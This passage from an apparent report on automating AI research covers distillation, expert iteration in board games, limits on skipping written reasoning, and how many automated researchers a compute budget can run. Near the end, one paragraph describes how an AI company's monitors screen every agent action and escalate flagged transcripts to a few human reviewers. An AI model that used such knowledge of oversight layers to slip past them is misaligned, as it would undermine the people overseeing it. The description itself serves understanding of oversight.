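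Stopping at the peak does not fully solve the problem, because different kinds of task peak at different times. Zhong and colleagues instead protect the student's successes. When an attempt succeeds, training ignores the teacher on any action that the student gave a higher probability than the teacher did, and raises that action's probability whenever it drops below one half. They tested this with two pairs of models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The final students beat the best intermediate versions from ordinary distillation in all six combinations, and the largest margin over a teacher was 20 points.

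The comparison favours the student, however, because the student had trained on 3,553 household tasks, the kind it was tested on, while the teacher, a general model, stayed frozen. With the same training, the teacher might well have stayed ahead.

### How broad the wins are

The results for students smaller than their teachers fall into a rough order. Scores in different rows are not comparable because they come from different tests.

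| Student | Teacher | Training | Tests | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B | Gemma 31B | Ordinary distillation | Household simulation | 82.8% at its peak, 73.7% at the end | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fang and colleagues' method | Six in mathematics | 76.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B with extra RL | Distilled RL | Ten in mathematics | 59.0% | 59.0% |
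| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Extrapolation | Four in mathematics | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fang and colleagues' method | Six in mathematics | 53.1% | 73.8% |

For each token, Fang and colleagues' method measures how far the student has moved from its pretrained version, and strengthens that change only where the teacher favours the same direction. The teacher therefore selects among tendencies the student already has, and large differences in style no longer dominate the training. The method raised the average score by 8 to 10 points over ordinary distillation in all five pairs of models they tested.

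But the student's win over Qwen3-30B-A3B does not show that a cheaper model can beat a more expensive one. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The 8-billion-parameter student uses all of its own, so it takes about a quarter of the memory but more than twice the arithmetic. If arithmetic is what limits a company's chips, the company could run fewer copies of the student than of the teacher. *ChartVerse* used a teacher of the same design, so the same doubt applies to its result. It does not apply to *Dr. OPD* and distilled RL, where both students and teachers use all their parameters for every token.

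The teacher's own training also matters. The small students that beat their teachers by the most had teachers that had not been trained on the task. When the teacher had received extra RL, the best small student only matched it.

### When the ceiling holds

A student has the most difficulty surpassing its teacher where it lacks a fact, because Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL passes on skills much better than facts. Checking the student's answers helps little with an obscure fact, since the student would have to guess it before a check could confirm it.

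The teacher's ability also limits the student when results are hard to check. Distilled RL, protecting successful actions and filtering out wrong answers all require knowing whether each attempt succeeded. Tests can establish this for code, as can a simulator for kitchen tasks. But it may take weeks to learn whether a decision about which experiment to run next was right, and until then the only available signal is the teacher's judgement. There is no reason to expect a student trained on that signal alone to develop better judgement than its teacher.

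A student can most easily surpass its teacher when the task is narrow, a program can score it, and the student can practise it far more than the teacher has. Much of the routine work in AI research fits this description, such as making code run faster while it still passes its tests. A student could plausibly equal or beat a general frontier model at such work, even if the student is much smaller. In the household simulation, a Qwen student with 2 billion parameters overtook a teacher with 27 billion. But the evidence comes from students of 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly in competition mathematics, and no experiment here shows a small student surpassing its teacher across the teacher's full range of abilities.

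## Turning search and long reasoning into weights

A model that solves a problem by searching, or by writing a long reasoning trace, repeats that work every time it faces a similar problem. Training on the results can build part of the work into the weights, so that later answers take far less computation. This amortisation would matter a great deal to a company running many automated researchers. Board games offer the clearest evidence, because the same program can play with or without search, and matches measure the difference in strength. In Go and chess, networks have learned much of what search finds, but the strongest programs still search. Language models can also do without some of their written reasoning steps, but not all of them.

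### How a network learns from a search

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program can choose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from the current position, returns more often to moves that have done well, and then plays the move it tried most. Ordinary search of this kind doesn't save its results for the next game.

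Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used a network to keep what the search found. They called the method expert iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The search studies each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. The network trains to predict those proportions.
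4. The search uses the improved network to decide where to look, and the next round begins.

The search is the teacher and the network is the student, but here the student also makes the teacher stronger.

The proportions are a better lesson than the chosen move alone, for the same reason that Hinton's soft targets are better than plain labels. If the search divides its attention evenly between two moves, the network learns that confusing them costs little. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the chosen moves and another on the proportions. Both predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the second played better by about 50 points on the Elo scale, which turns match results into ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent scores on average

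1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points is worth about three games in four.

After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. The network had amortised the search, matching its 10,000 simulations per move with a single evaluation of each position.

The loop can continue because the network makes the search stronger. Search guided by the network won 97% of its games against unguided search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. With twice as many simulations, unguided search won only 56% of its games, a lead of about 40. If every doubling were worth that much, unguided search would need more than 10,000 times as many simulations to catch up. Consulting the network made each simulation take about twice as long, but this slowdown was small compared with the gain in strength.

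A DeepMind team independently developed the same loop for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and it learns to match the proportion of the search spent on each move and the final result of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, with 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

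### How strong the network is alone

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Its network alone, playing the move it considered most probable, had a rating of 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet training had brought the network, without any search, within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 by searching on 176 processors.

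Chess programs show smaller gaps, partly because the comparisons used shorter searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a much smaller model for two and a half days on eight processors and measured it against the chess program Stockfish. The three sets of ratings use different scales, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

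| Program | Network alone | With search | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Braun's model (chess) | 1,658 | 2,456 | 100 simulations |
| Braun's model (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

Each tenfold increase in search adds less than the one before. Going from 100 simulations to 1,000 raised Braun's model by 469 points, going to 10,000 added 189, and going to 100,000 added 137. Part of this decline may come from the largest searches examining several lines at once to save time, which can make them slightly less accurate.

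Ruoss and colleagues also tried to put search into a network. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, at 50 milliseconds per move, and trained networks to reproduce its evaluations. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in the tournament. Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training data, reached 2,711, so the network would be expected to score about 9% against it. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling the size again added only 40. The researchers concluded that closing the gap might need a different design rather than a larger network.

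Stockfish spent the equivalent of nearly 8,900 days labelling the data. At the same setting, and assuming 40 moves per side, it could have played one side of about 13 million games in that time. The student would therefore have to play at least that many games before distillation saved any computing time overall, even if running the student took none. In fact the student is slow, since it evaluates each of the 30 or so legal moves separately, and the researchers call it impractical for tournaments with limited computing power.

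Part of the gap between a network and its search may come from how the network learned. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. How often a search tried a move is only a rough guide to which move wins when no search will follow. The training games also contain positions that a searching player reaches, while a player without search gets into different difficult positions. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch in positions.

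Researchers took Leela's strongest network for play without search and trained it for about 2,000 further steps on games against itself, with winning as the reward. Its score on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its score on problems with a forced mate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In nearly all the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the winning move second or third before the extra training. It solved no new puzzles where it had originally given the winning move a probability below about 5%.

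Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 points of playing strength. Training a cheap model on tasks that are easy to score can therefore make it worse at the work those scores are supposed to represent.

Claims that such networks play like grandmasters also call for caution. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people but 2,299 against programs. Miłosz and colleagues point out that nobody has tested these networks in slow games under classical tournament conditions.

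### Trading training against running

A developer can make a game-playing AI stronger by training it longer or letting it search longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between the two by training about 200 networks to play Hex on boards of different sizes and testing them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much computing power needed about 15 times less in play to reach the same strength. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

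If T is the computing power used in training and I is the amount used per move, players of equal strength lie on a curve of the form

T^1.18 × I = constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Over N moves the developer pays T + N × I in total. Minimising this total along the curve gives a simple rule, which is to spend about 1.18 times as much on training as on all the later play.

Suppose a developer uses 1 million units of compute on training and expects to use 10 million on search. Raising training to 3.1 million cuts search to 2.6 million at the same strength, which reduces the total from 11 million to 5.7 million. If the developer instead expected to use a billion units on search, the best plan would use about 26 million on training and 22 million on search. The more a developer intends to use a model, the more it gains by moving work into training, which is why the argument appeals to anyone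 planning to run millions of copies.

Jones was at first surprised that training could replace search on such favourable terms, since search concentrates on a single position while training has to prepare for all of them. Amortisation is therefore worthwhile for a kind of problem that comes up constantly, but search is better for a problem that comes up once.

There is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere, because Hex on a small board is simple enough for these networks to reach perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found strength rising with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't show how much search the extra training could replace.

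For language models, the rate depends heavily on task difficulty. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the older GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 could handle tasks of more than two hours. More tokens could partly make up for less training on ten-minute tasks, but no practical number would have been enough on two-hour tasks.

### Removing written steps from language models

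Anthony and colleagues compared their network to intuition and their search to deliberate thought, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. A language model's closest equivalent to System 2 is the text it writes before it answers. Developers can compress that text by training the model to shorten it or to answer without it.

In 2024, researchers at Meta tested the direct approach in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a model work through each question several times using a slow method, kept the answers that most attempts agreed on, deleted the intermediate text and trained the model to give the answer immediately. This worked for tasks such as ignoring an irrelevant opinion in a prompt or judging which of two responses was better, but it did not work well for school mathematics, where the model had relied on written calculation.

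Removing the steps gradually can work better. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning), Yuntian Deng and colleagues first train a model to write out every step. They then delete a few tokens from the beginning of the reasoning, train again, and repeat until only the answer is left. For 24 × 13, the full version might contain 24 × 10 = 240, then 24 × 3 = 72, then the sum, 312. Once the first product is deleted, the model has to compute it internally but can still write out the rest, so it has only a little more to learn at each stage.

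With this method, a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost without error and without writing any steps. The same model trained directly on answers failed beyond four digits. The method was less successful on school mathematics, where a model with 7 billion parameters solved about half of the problems without writing steps. It solved fewer when trained on answers alone and more when it wrote the steps out.

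The small students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are cheaper per token, but they still reason at length before they answer.

Developers can shorten the reasoning without eliminating it. Moonshot's January 2025 report on its Kimi k1.5 model describes sampling several responses to a problem and training on the shortest correct one, as well as using RL that rewards brevity. Developers can also train on summaries of a teacher's reasoning, as in OpenAI's experiment.

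Small students may also need separate training in when to stop. *Solving Without Stopping* found that distilled students often keep generating until they reach the length limit, and it gives a reason why the smallest do so most. Before distillation, the 4-billion-parameter student had a correct answer 52% of the time when it ended its reasoning, compared with 13% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 89% for the teacher. The teacher's scores discouraged stopping after a wrong answer, which is when the small students usually stopped. After about six training steps, the share of responses finished within the length limit fell from 62% to 21% for the largest student and from 58% to 11% for the smallest.

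In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well models do without written reasoning by asking them to answer competition-style mathematics problems immediately. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that would take a person about three and a half minutes, and that this length had been doubling roughly every nine months. Claude estimated the human times, so the figure is approximate. The trend still suggests that developers are putting more reasoning into the weights each year, although the same models can do hours of work when they write as they go.

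Chess gives a rougher comparison. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests against other programs on the website Lichess, their specialised network reached a rating of 2,299. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continued the written record of a game, reached 1,755. Written reasoning has not closed this gap. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known case of a language model reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

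### Why some steps have to be written

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Operations within a layer run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform only about 100 sequential steps before it produces its next token. Each token it writes and reads back allows another 100, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 100,000 steps.

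Suppose there is a ball under one of five cups, and the model reads a list of swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. If it writes the ball's position after each swap, every step is a simple lookup. If it has to answer at once, it must combine the whole list within its layers. It can do this faster than one swap per layer, because one layer can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and so on. Six rounds are then enough for 64 swaps, and in general

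rounds needed ≈ log₂(number of swaps)

Each doubling of the list takes one more round, so any fixed stack eventually runs out of layers.

Other problems have no such shortcut. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeat this a thousand times. If the factors of the fixed number are unknown, nobody knows a way to get the result much faster than doing the steps in order. A model with 100 layers has no prospect of doing this before its first token, however much it is trained, but it could do it easily by writing down each remainder.

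William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this argument precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer that answers immediately cannot solve some simple problems, such as following a machine with a few states through a long input. It can solve problems of that kind if it first writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. With many more tokens, it can in principle solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for arithmetic expressions and systems of equations. A transformer of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow impractically fast as the problems got longer, while one of constant size can solve them by writing out the derivation.

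These proofs rest on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and they concern problems of unlimited length. They do not rule out solving a particular short problem in one pass. A deep model can carry out many of the steps that a beginner would write down in a single pass, and training can teach it to merge several familiar steps into one.

The theory helps explain which abilities compress. Multiplication takes many steps on paper, but a network can compute the partial products in parallel and add them in a few rounds, so Deng and colleagues' result does not conflict with the limit. Recognising a familiar error message, judging a chess position or recalling a standard proof technique also suits a single pass, because the model matches the situation to many others at once. Working out what an unfamiliar program will print, or following the state of a long experiment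 from its log, requires a sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

An automated researcher would do a good deal of both. It can hand some of the sequential work to software by running a program instead of simulating it, which requires neither written reasoning nor a larger model. But it still has to plan around the result, and revise the plan when the result is unexpected, one step at a time.

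Making a model smaller can also make it harder to shorten its reasoning. A student with fewer layers does fewer rounds of computation per token, so it may need more written steps than its teacher to solve the same problem. Adding layers without adding parameters does not always help. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a chess network while keeping its parameter count fixed, its puzzle score was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, perhaps because the deeper networks had narrower layers.

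### How far the ladder goes

The ladder Branwen expects for language models is expert iteration on a larger scale. According to Anthony and colleagues, the gain from each round depends on how much better the search is than the network guiding it and how close the new network comes to the search's performance. If the search is G points better than the old network and the new network recovers a fraction c of that lead, the round gains c × G points.

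Suppose G is 400 and c is 0.75, so the first round gains 300 points. If the lead halves in every round, the next rounds gain 150, 75 and so on, and the total never exceeds 600. If the lead shrinks by a tenth each round, the limit is 3,000. The total gain from a real ladder therefore depends on how fast the lead shrinks and whether the network can keep absorbing it.

In Hex, later networks playing without search beat the searches used to train earlier ones, so the gains continued well past the first round of training. New network designs can also increase strength. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a redesigned network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network made the full program, which still searches, more than 100 points stronger, while a typical new release of a major chess program gains less than 50.

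The AlphaGo Zero figures suggest that a ladder can also end because the network stops absorbing what search adds, even while search still plays much better. After 40 days of training, the program with search was still 2,130 Elo points ahead of its network alone. That comparison used longer searches than training did, but it suggests that the network was not held back by a lack of better play to imitate. A developer can still use the stronger program by running the search at every move, but amortisation was supposed to remove that computation.

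Shrinking the student also weakens it at each level of search. Braun distilled his chess model into a student with 1.33 million parameters. The student trailed its teacher by 176 points when each ran 25 simulations and by 258 when each ran 250, because good guidance helps a search more as it gets deeper. With the computing power the teacher used for 25 simulations, the student could run 58, and the gap was only 38 points.

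An even smaller student, about a thirteenth of its teacher's size, was still 166 points behind. It could run only about three times as many simulations in the same time, because the rest of the program does not shrink with the network. If the same holds for language models, a compressed model doing research could come close to its teacher on short tasks and fall further behind on long ones.

The loop also needs a reliable result to learn from, even in a game with fixed rules. In an early version of his system, Braun used only shallow searches in long endgames to save computing power, and left those endgames out of most training. The network then failed to finish games it was winning, and at the worst point 27% to 32% of games hit the length limit. The system labelled those games with an estimate from a shallow search, so more than a third of the new training examples had a guess instead of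 a result. The guesses made the network worse at endgames, which led to more unfinished games. Play recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame and made several other changes.

Braun had a related problem deciding when to replace one network with a larger one. At first, the system compared how well each fitted the training data, and it promoted a larger network that was about 270 points weaker than the one it replaced. The larger network fitted the data better because it had trained on it for longer. After that, Braun required a new network to be competitive in matches.

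Research plans have no equivalent of a Hex match, and searching over them also takes more computation. A Hex program can simulate every consequence of a move exactly with very little computation, while trying a research plan may take days of computing.

Language models have so far shown more clearly that distillation improves single attempts than that it improves the next round of search. In *Solving Without Stopping*, distillation made every student better at solving problems in one attempt. The next round of search starts from the problems a student can solve in many attempts. The share of these rose by 5 to 9 percentage points in four of the six set-ups described earlier, but fell by 4 and 7 points in the other two, both with small students that wrote reasoning traces. The students learned from a larger model's scores and not from their own best solutions, so this did not fully test whether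 repeated rounds of search and distillation keep improving a model. In Hex, the equivalent measure, the strength of the search after the network had learned from it, improved by about 600 points in a single round.

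## How many automated researchers a fixed compute budget supports

Published estimates agree that a company with a fixed stock of chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model, and more copies of a distilled one. How much research those copies would do is far less certain, because nobody knows how long an AI system would have to think to match one second of an expert's thought. A cheaper automated researcher also adds less than its price suggests, because the company must also pay to make it, check its work and run its experiments.

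### From chips to copies

The calculation needs four numbers:

copies = (chips × share used for researchers × tokens per second per chip) / tokens per second per copy

Suppose a company has a million chips and runs automated researchers on 6% of them. If each chip produces 100 tokens a second and each researcher writes 50, the company can run 120,000 researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when AI systems help to build better ones, found no public data on what AI companies spend on running models for their own research. It cites OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share itself can't be calculated from that growth rate without a starting figure.

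The number of tokens per chip depends on how the company sets up its chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates this number for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a cache, which is a stored record of the text that copy of the model has read and written so far. Copies on the same chip can share the weights, but each needs its own cache.

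Dean imagines a specialised chip for 2027 that can read 720 terabytes a second, about 200 times as much as an H100, NVIDIA's standard AI chip of 2024. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at four bits each, takes up 5 of the chip's 16 terabytes of memory, leaving 11 for caches. That is enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. To write one more token for every copy, the chip reads its whole memory, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

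The company could instead spread the model over ten chips and serve only ten copies from them. The same thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would work 30 times as fast, but together they would produce about a fifteenth as much text.

These figures assume that each copy holds 20,000 tokens of text and that the software compresses the cache. Without compression, the cache of the model Dean describes would take roughly 250 gigabytes, and each chip would have room for only about 44 copies. An agent several hours into a task may hold far more than 20,000 tokens, which also reduces the number of copies.

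### Two published estimates

Eth and Davidson estimate that in 2025 the chips a company had just used to train a model could have run hundreds of thousands of copies of that model, each writing about ten words a second.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one. Suppose the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 2.3 million tokens a second. The same chips could write about 7 million tokens a second, enough for half a million copies writing ten words a second each. The true number would be lower, because fetching data from memory slows down writing more than training. The model's size cancels out, since a larger model needs more arithmetic for both training and writing. But larger models usually train on more text, so the number of copies grows with each generation. Eth and Davidson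 expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

Dean starts from the leading developer's total compute, which he expects to equal 7 million H100s in early 2027 and 15 million by the end of that year. He expects the developer to run automated researchers on only 6% of it, because more researchers would leave too little compute for their experiments. The forecast's summary gives a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is less than half as much text in total.

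The two estimates can be compared by multiplying the number of copies by their speed and dividing by the time a copy needs to match one second of expert thought. The last column below uses 3,000 seconds for that time, in line with Eth and Davidson's guess of thousands of seconds for the first systems able to do the whole job.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent number of experts |
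|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson's example | 10 million | 1 | 3,300 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Dean, end of 2027, detailed table | 600,000 | about 37 | 7,500 |
| Dean, end of 2027, summary | 1 million | 50 | 17,000 |

The estimates in this column differ much less than the numbers of copies do. The figure of 3,000 matters far more than any other figure. If a copy needed only one second, rather than 3,000, to match one second of an expert's work, the workforce of early 2027 would equal 6 million experts instead of 2,000.

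Software progress would shrink that figure. If efficiency doubled every six months, the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years, the figure would take almost six years to fall from 3,000 to 1. They think a large automated workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two, which would cut this to between one and two years. But a company whose copies do the work of only a few thousand experts does not yet have a workforce that large, so the early doublings would probably be slower.

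### What one company runs today

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is a tenth of the number Dean expects a leading company to run in early 2027. OpenAI's 100-fold growth in half a year suggests that a company could close a tenfold gap quickly.

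Anthropic says its monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or at least one every 80 seconds per agent on average. Agents spend some of their time waiting for programs and experiments to finish, so 30,000 agents may need fewer chips than 30,000 copies generating text continuously.

By Dean's calculation, 30,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model would fit on 68 of his imagined chips, which together have the memory and bandwidth of about 14,000 H100s. That is 0.3% of the 4 million that he expected the leading company to use on average in 2026, or about 3% without the compressed cache. This check is rough because Anthropic's chip count and model sizes are not public, but it suggests that something besides chips limited the number of agents in August, such as a shortage of tasks they could do well or of people to check the results.

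Agents also do not yet do the full job of a researcher. In the research Anthropic measured, Claude never worked fully autonomously, and it led the work under human supervision in only about a quarter of it.

### Replacing the model with a student

Dean expects the most capable model to shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027, partly through distillation. A model a fifth of the size does not automatically allow five times as many copies, because the caches take up memory too. On Dean's chip, with every copy still writing 45 tokens a second, the result depends on how much the cache shrinks along with the weights:

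| Model | Weights | Cache per copy | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 terabytes | 25 gigabytes | 440 |
| Student with an equally large cache | 1 terabyte | 25 gigabytes | 600 |
| Student with as many layers, but narrower ones | 1 terabyte | 11 gigabytes | 1,340 |
| Student with a cache a fifth as large | 1 terabyte | 5 gigabytes | 3,000 |

The gain therefore ranges from 1.4 times to almost seven times. A developer that wants many researchers has to give the student a small cache as well as few parameters. If it runs a few very fast researchers instead, the weights account for nearly all the reading time, and a student a fifth of the size runs four to five times as fast, depending on its cache.

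The student is usually less able than its teacher, so the company also needs to know how many weaker copies are worth one stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective number of AI researchers as the number of copies multiplied by a factor for quality. Using estimates from 2023, they find that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies.

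GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and scores 4.9 points lower. At these rates, a company would need between 2.1 and 4.4 copies of Luna to replace one copy of Sol. It can run five for the same money, which is equivalent to between 1.1 and 2.4 copies of Sol. A student that costs a fifth as much stops being worth running for research once it lags by somewhere between 5.4 and 10.7 points, or about five to nine months of progress at the frontier.

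Cunningham and colleagues warn that the exchange rate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. It also assumes that enough weak copies can always replace a strong one, which is false for tasks that the student never solves.

### Paying for the student

A developer that distils a model pays for the text that the teacher writes and for training the student on it. The student repays this cost a little at a time, whenever it writes a token that the teacher would otherwise have written:

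tokens needed to break even = (cost of teacher's text + cost of training) / (teacher's cost per token − student's cost per token)

Suppose the student takes 1 unit of compute per token to run and 3 to train, and the teacher takes 5 per token to run. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. At that scale, generating the teacher's text would take 20 billion units and training the student would take 12 billion. Each token the student writes in place of the teacher saves 4 units, so the student would have saved as much compute as its distillation used after writing 8 billion tokens.

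That kind of distillation transfers a fairly narrow set of skills. Dean guesses how much computation went into something much broader, the synthetic data that OpenAI produced in 2024. He supposes that OpenAI used a fifth of its computing power, about 50,000 H100s, to generate data for the whole year. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would have written about 480 trillion tokens, and OpenAI would have kept one in 16, or 30 trillion, after searching and grading. Generating the data would have taken about two and a half times as much computation as training GPT-4o on it. OpenAI probably used the data to build better models rather than smaller ones, so this is a high estimate for distillation.

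If a developer spent that much on a student with the running costs in the example, the student would have to write about 620 trillion tokens to repay it. How long that takes depends on how many researchers the company runs:

| Workforce | Time to repay 4 billion tokens, all kept | Time to repay 30 trillion tokens, one in 16 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents, if each writes 45 tokens a second | Under 2 hours | 15 years |
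| Dean's 300,000 copies in early 2027 | 2 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Dean's 600,000 copies at the end of 2027 | Half a minute | 4 weeks |

The break-even time matters because the developer has to distill again for each new frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 within two months of each other. A student that takes three and a half months to break even would be a copy of an outdated teacher before it had saved any compute overall. The smaller amount of compute is negligible even if the developer spends it every week.

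The developer can reduce the larger compute requirement by starting from the previous student instead of a new one, or by using on-policy distillation, which takes less computing power to run the teacher. It can also sell the student. Dean puts the share of the company's chips in early 2027 at 20% for customers and 6% for automated researchers, so a student that served both would make up for the compute used to create it more than four times as fast as one used only for research. If a company sells a small model anyway, using it for research adds almost nothing to the compute needed to make it.

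With a fixed stock of chips, however, any computing power the company uses for teaching is unavailable for running automated researchers. Dean's best guess is that in early 2027, 27% of the chips go to writing synthetic data, more than four times the share that runs researchers.

### Cost per accepted result

Cost per copy leaves out the attempts that fail. If a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five, the company pays for five attempts on average to get one good result, and it has to check each of them to find out which one that was:

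cost per accepted result = (running cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose a large model uses 5 units of compute per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a student model uses 1 unit and succeeds 20% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Large model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 15.0 |

If checking uses none of the budget, the student produces more results than the larger model. If each check uses 1 unit, the two produce the same number, and at 2 units the student produces fewer, even though the company could run five times as many copies of it. This is because a check uses the same amount whichever model did the work, and the student needs three times as many checks for each result.

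Automatic checks can be cheap. Dean allows for a safety monitor that costs a tenth as much to run as the model it watches and reads half of its text, which adds 5% to the running cost. Anthropic's figures suggest that such checks also need little human labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor examines every action by the agents before it takes effect, that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. But these monitors look for dangerous behaviour and do not check whether the research is right.

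Anthropic still relies partly on people to check its models' work, and human code review has already become a bottleneck there, according to The Decoder. When reviewers' time is the limit, running costs hardly matter. If reviewers can read 100 attempts a week, they will accept 60 from the large model or 20 from the student, however many copies the company runs.

The formula makes two assumptions that favour the student. It assumes that the check never makes a mistake. If the check lets through 5% of bad attempts, about 3% of the large model's accepted results are wrong, but 17% of the student's are, because the student fails much more often. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A student that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a success rate of 20%, but repeating its attempts would waste money.

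Success rates can also rise quickly, which favours the student. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached nearly the maximum score 15 months later. If a student made the same progress and reached 90%, its cost per accepted result at the highest checking cost in the table would fall from 15 to 3.3.

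### Five times the researchers on the same chips

Even if every copy produces good work, five times as many researchers do not produce five times as much research, because they share the same chips for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with an exponent of 0.5 for researchers, five times as many researchers give √5, or about 2.2, times the research input.

The exponent is therefore as important as the saving from distillation, and Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate it from a company's budget. If another dollar spent on researchers produced more than another dollar spent on experiments, the company would move money from experiments to researchers until the two were equal. Each input's share of spending would then equal its exponent, so a company that spends half its research budget on researchers has an exponent of 0.5.

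Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which would put the exponent for human researchers at about a third. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 implies an exponent of about 0.15 for automated researchers, since it gives 6% of the chips to running them and 35% to their experiments.

| Assumption | Research input from researchers who cost a fifth as much |
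|---|---|
| Only researchers matter | 5.0 times |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| Exponent of a third, from the share of salaries | 1.7 times |
| Exponent of 0.15, from Dean's forecast | 1.3 times |
| Dean's forecast, if each researcher needs a fixed amount of experiments | 1.1 times |

The last row does not use Davidson and Houlden's formula. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute for experiments to do any work, running researchers on less compute only frees chips that used to run them. In Dean's forecast, so few chips run researchers that the company gains about 13%.

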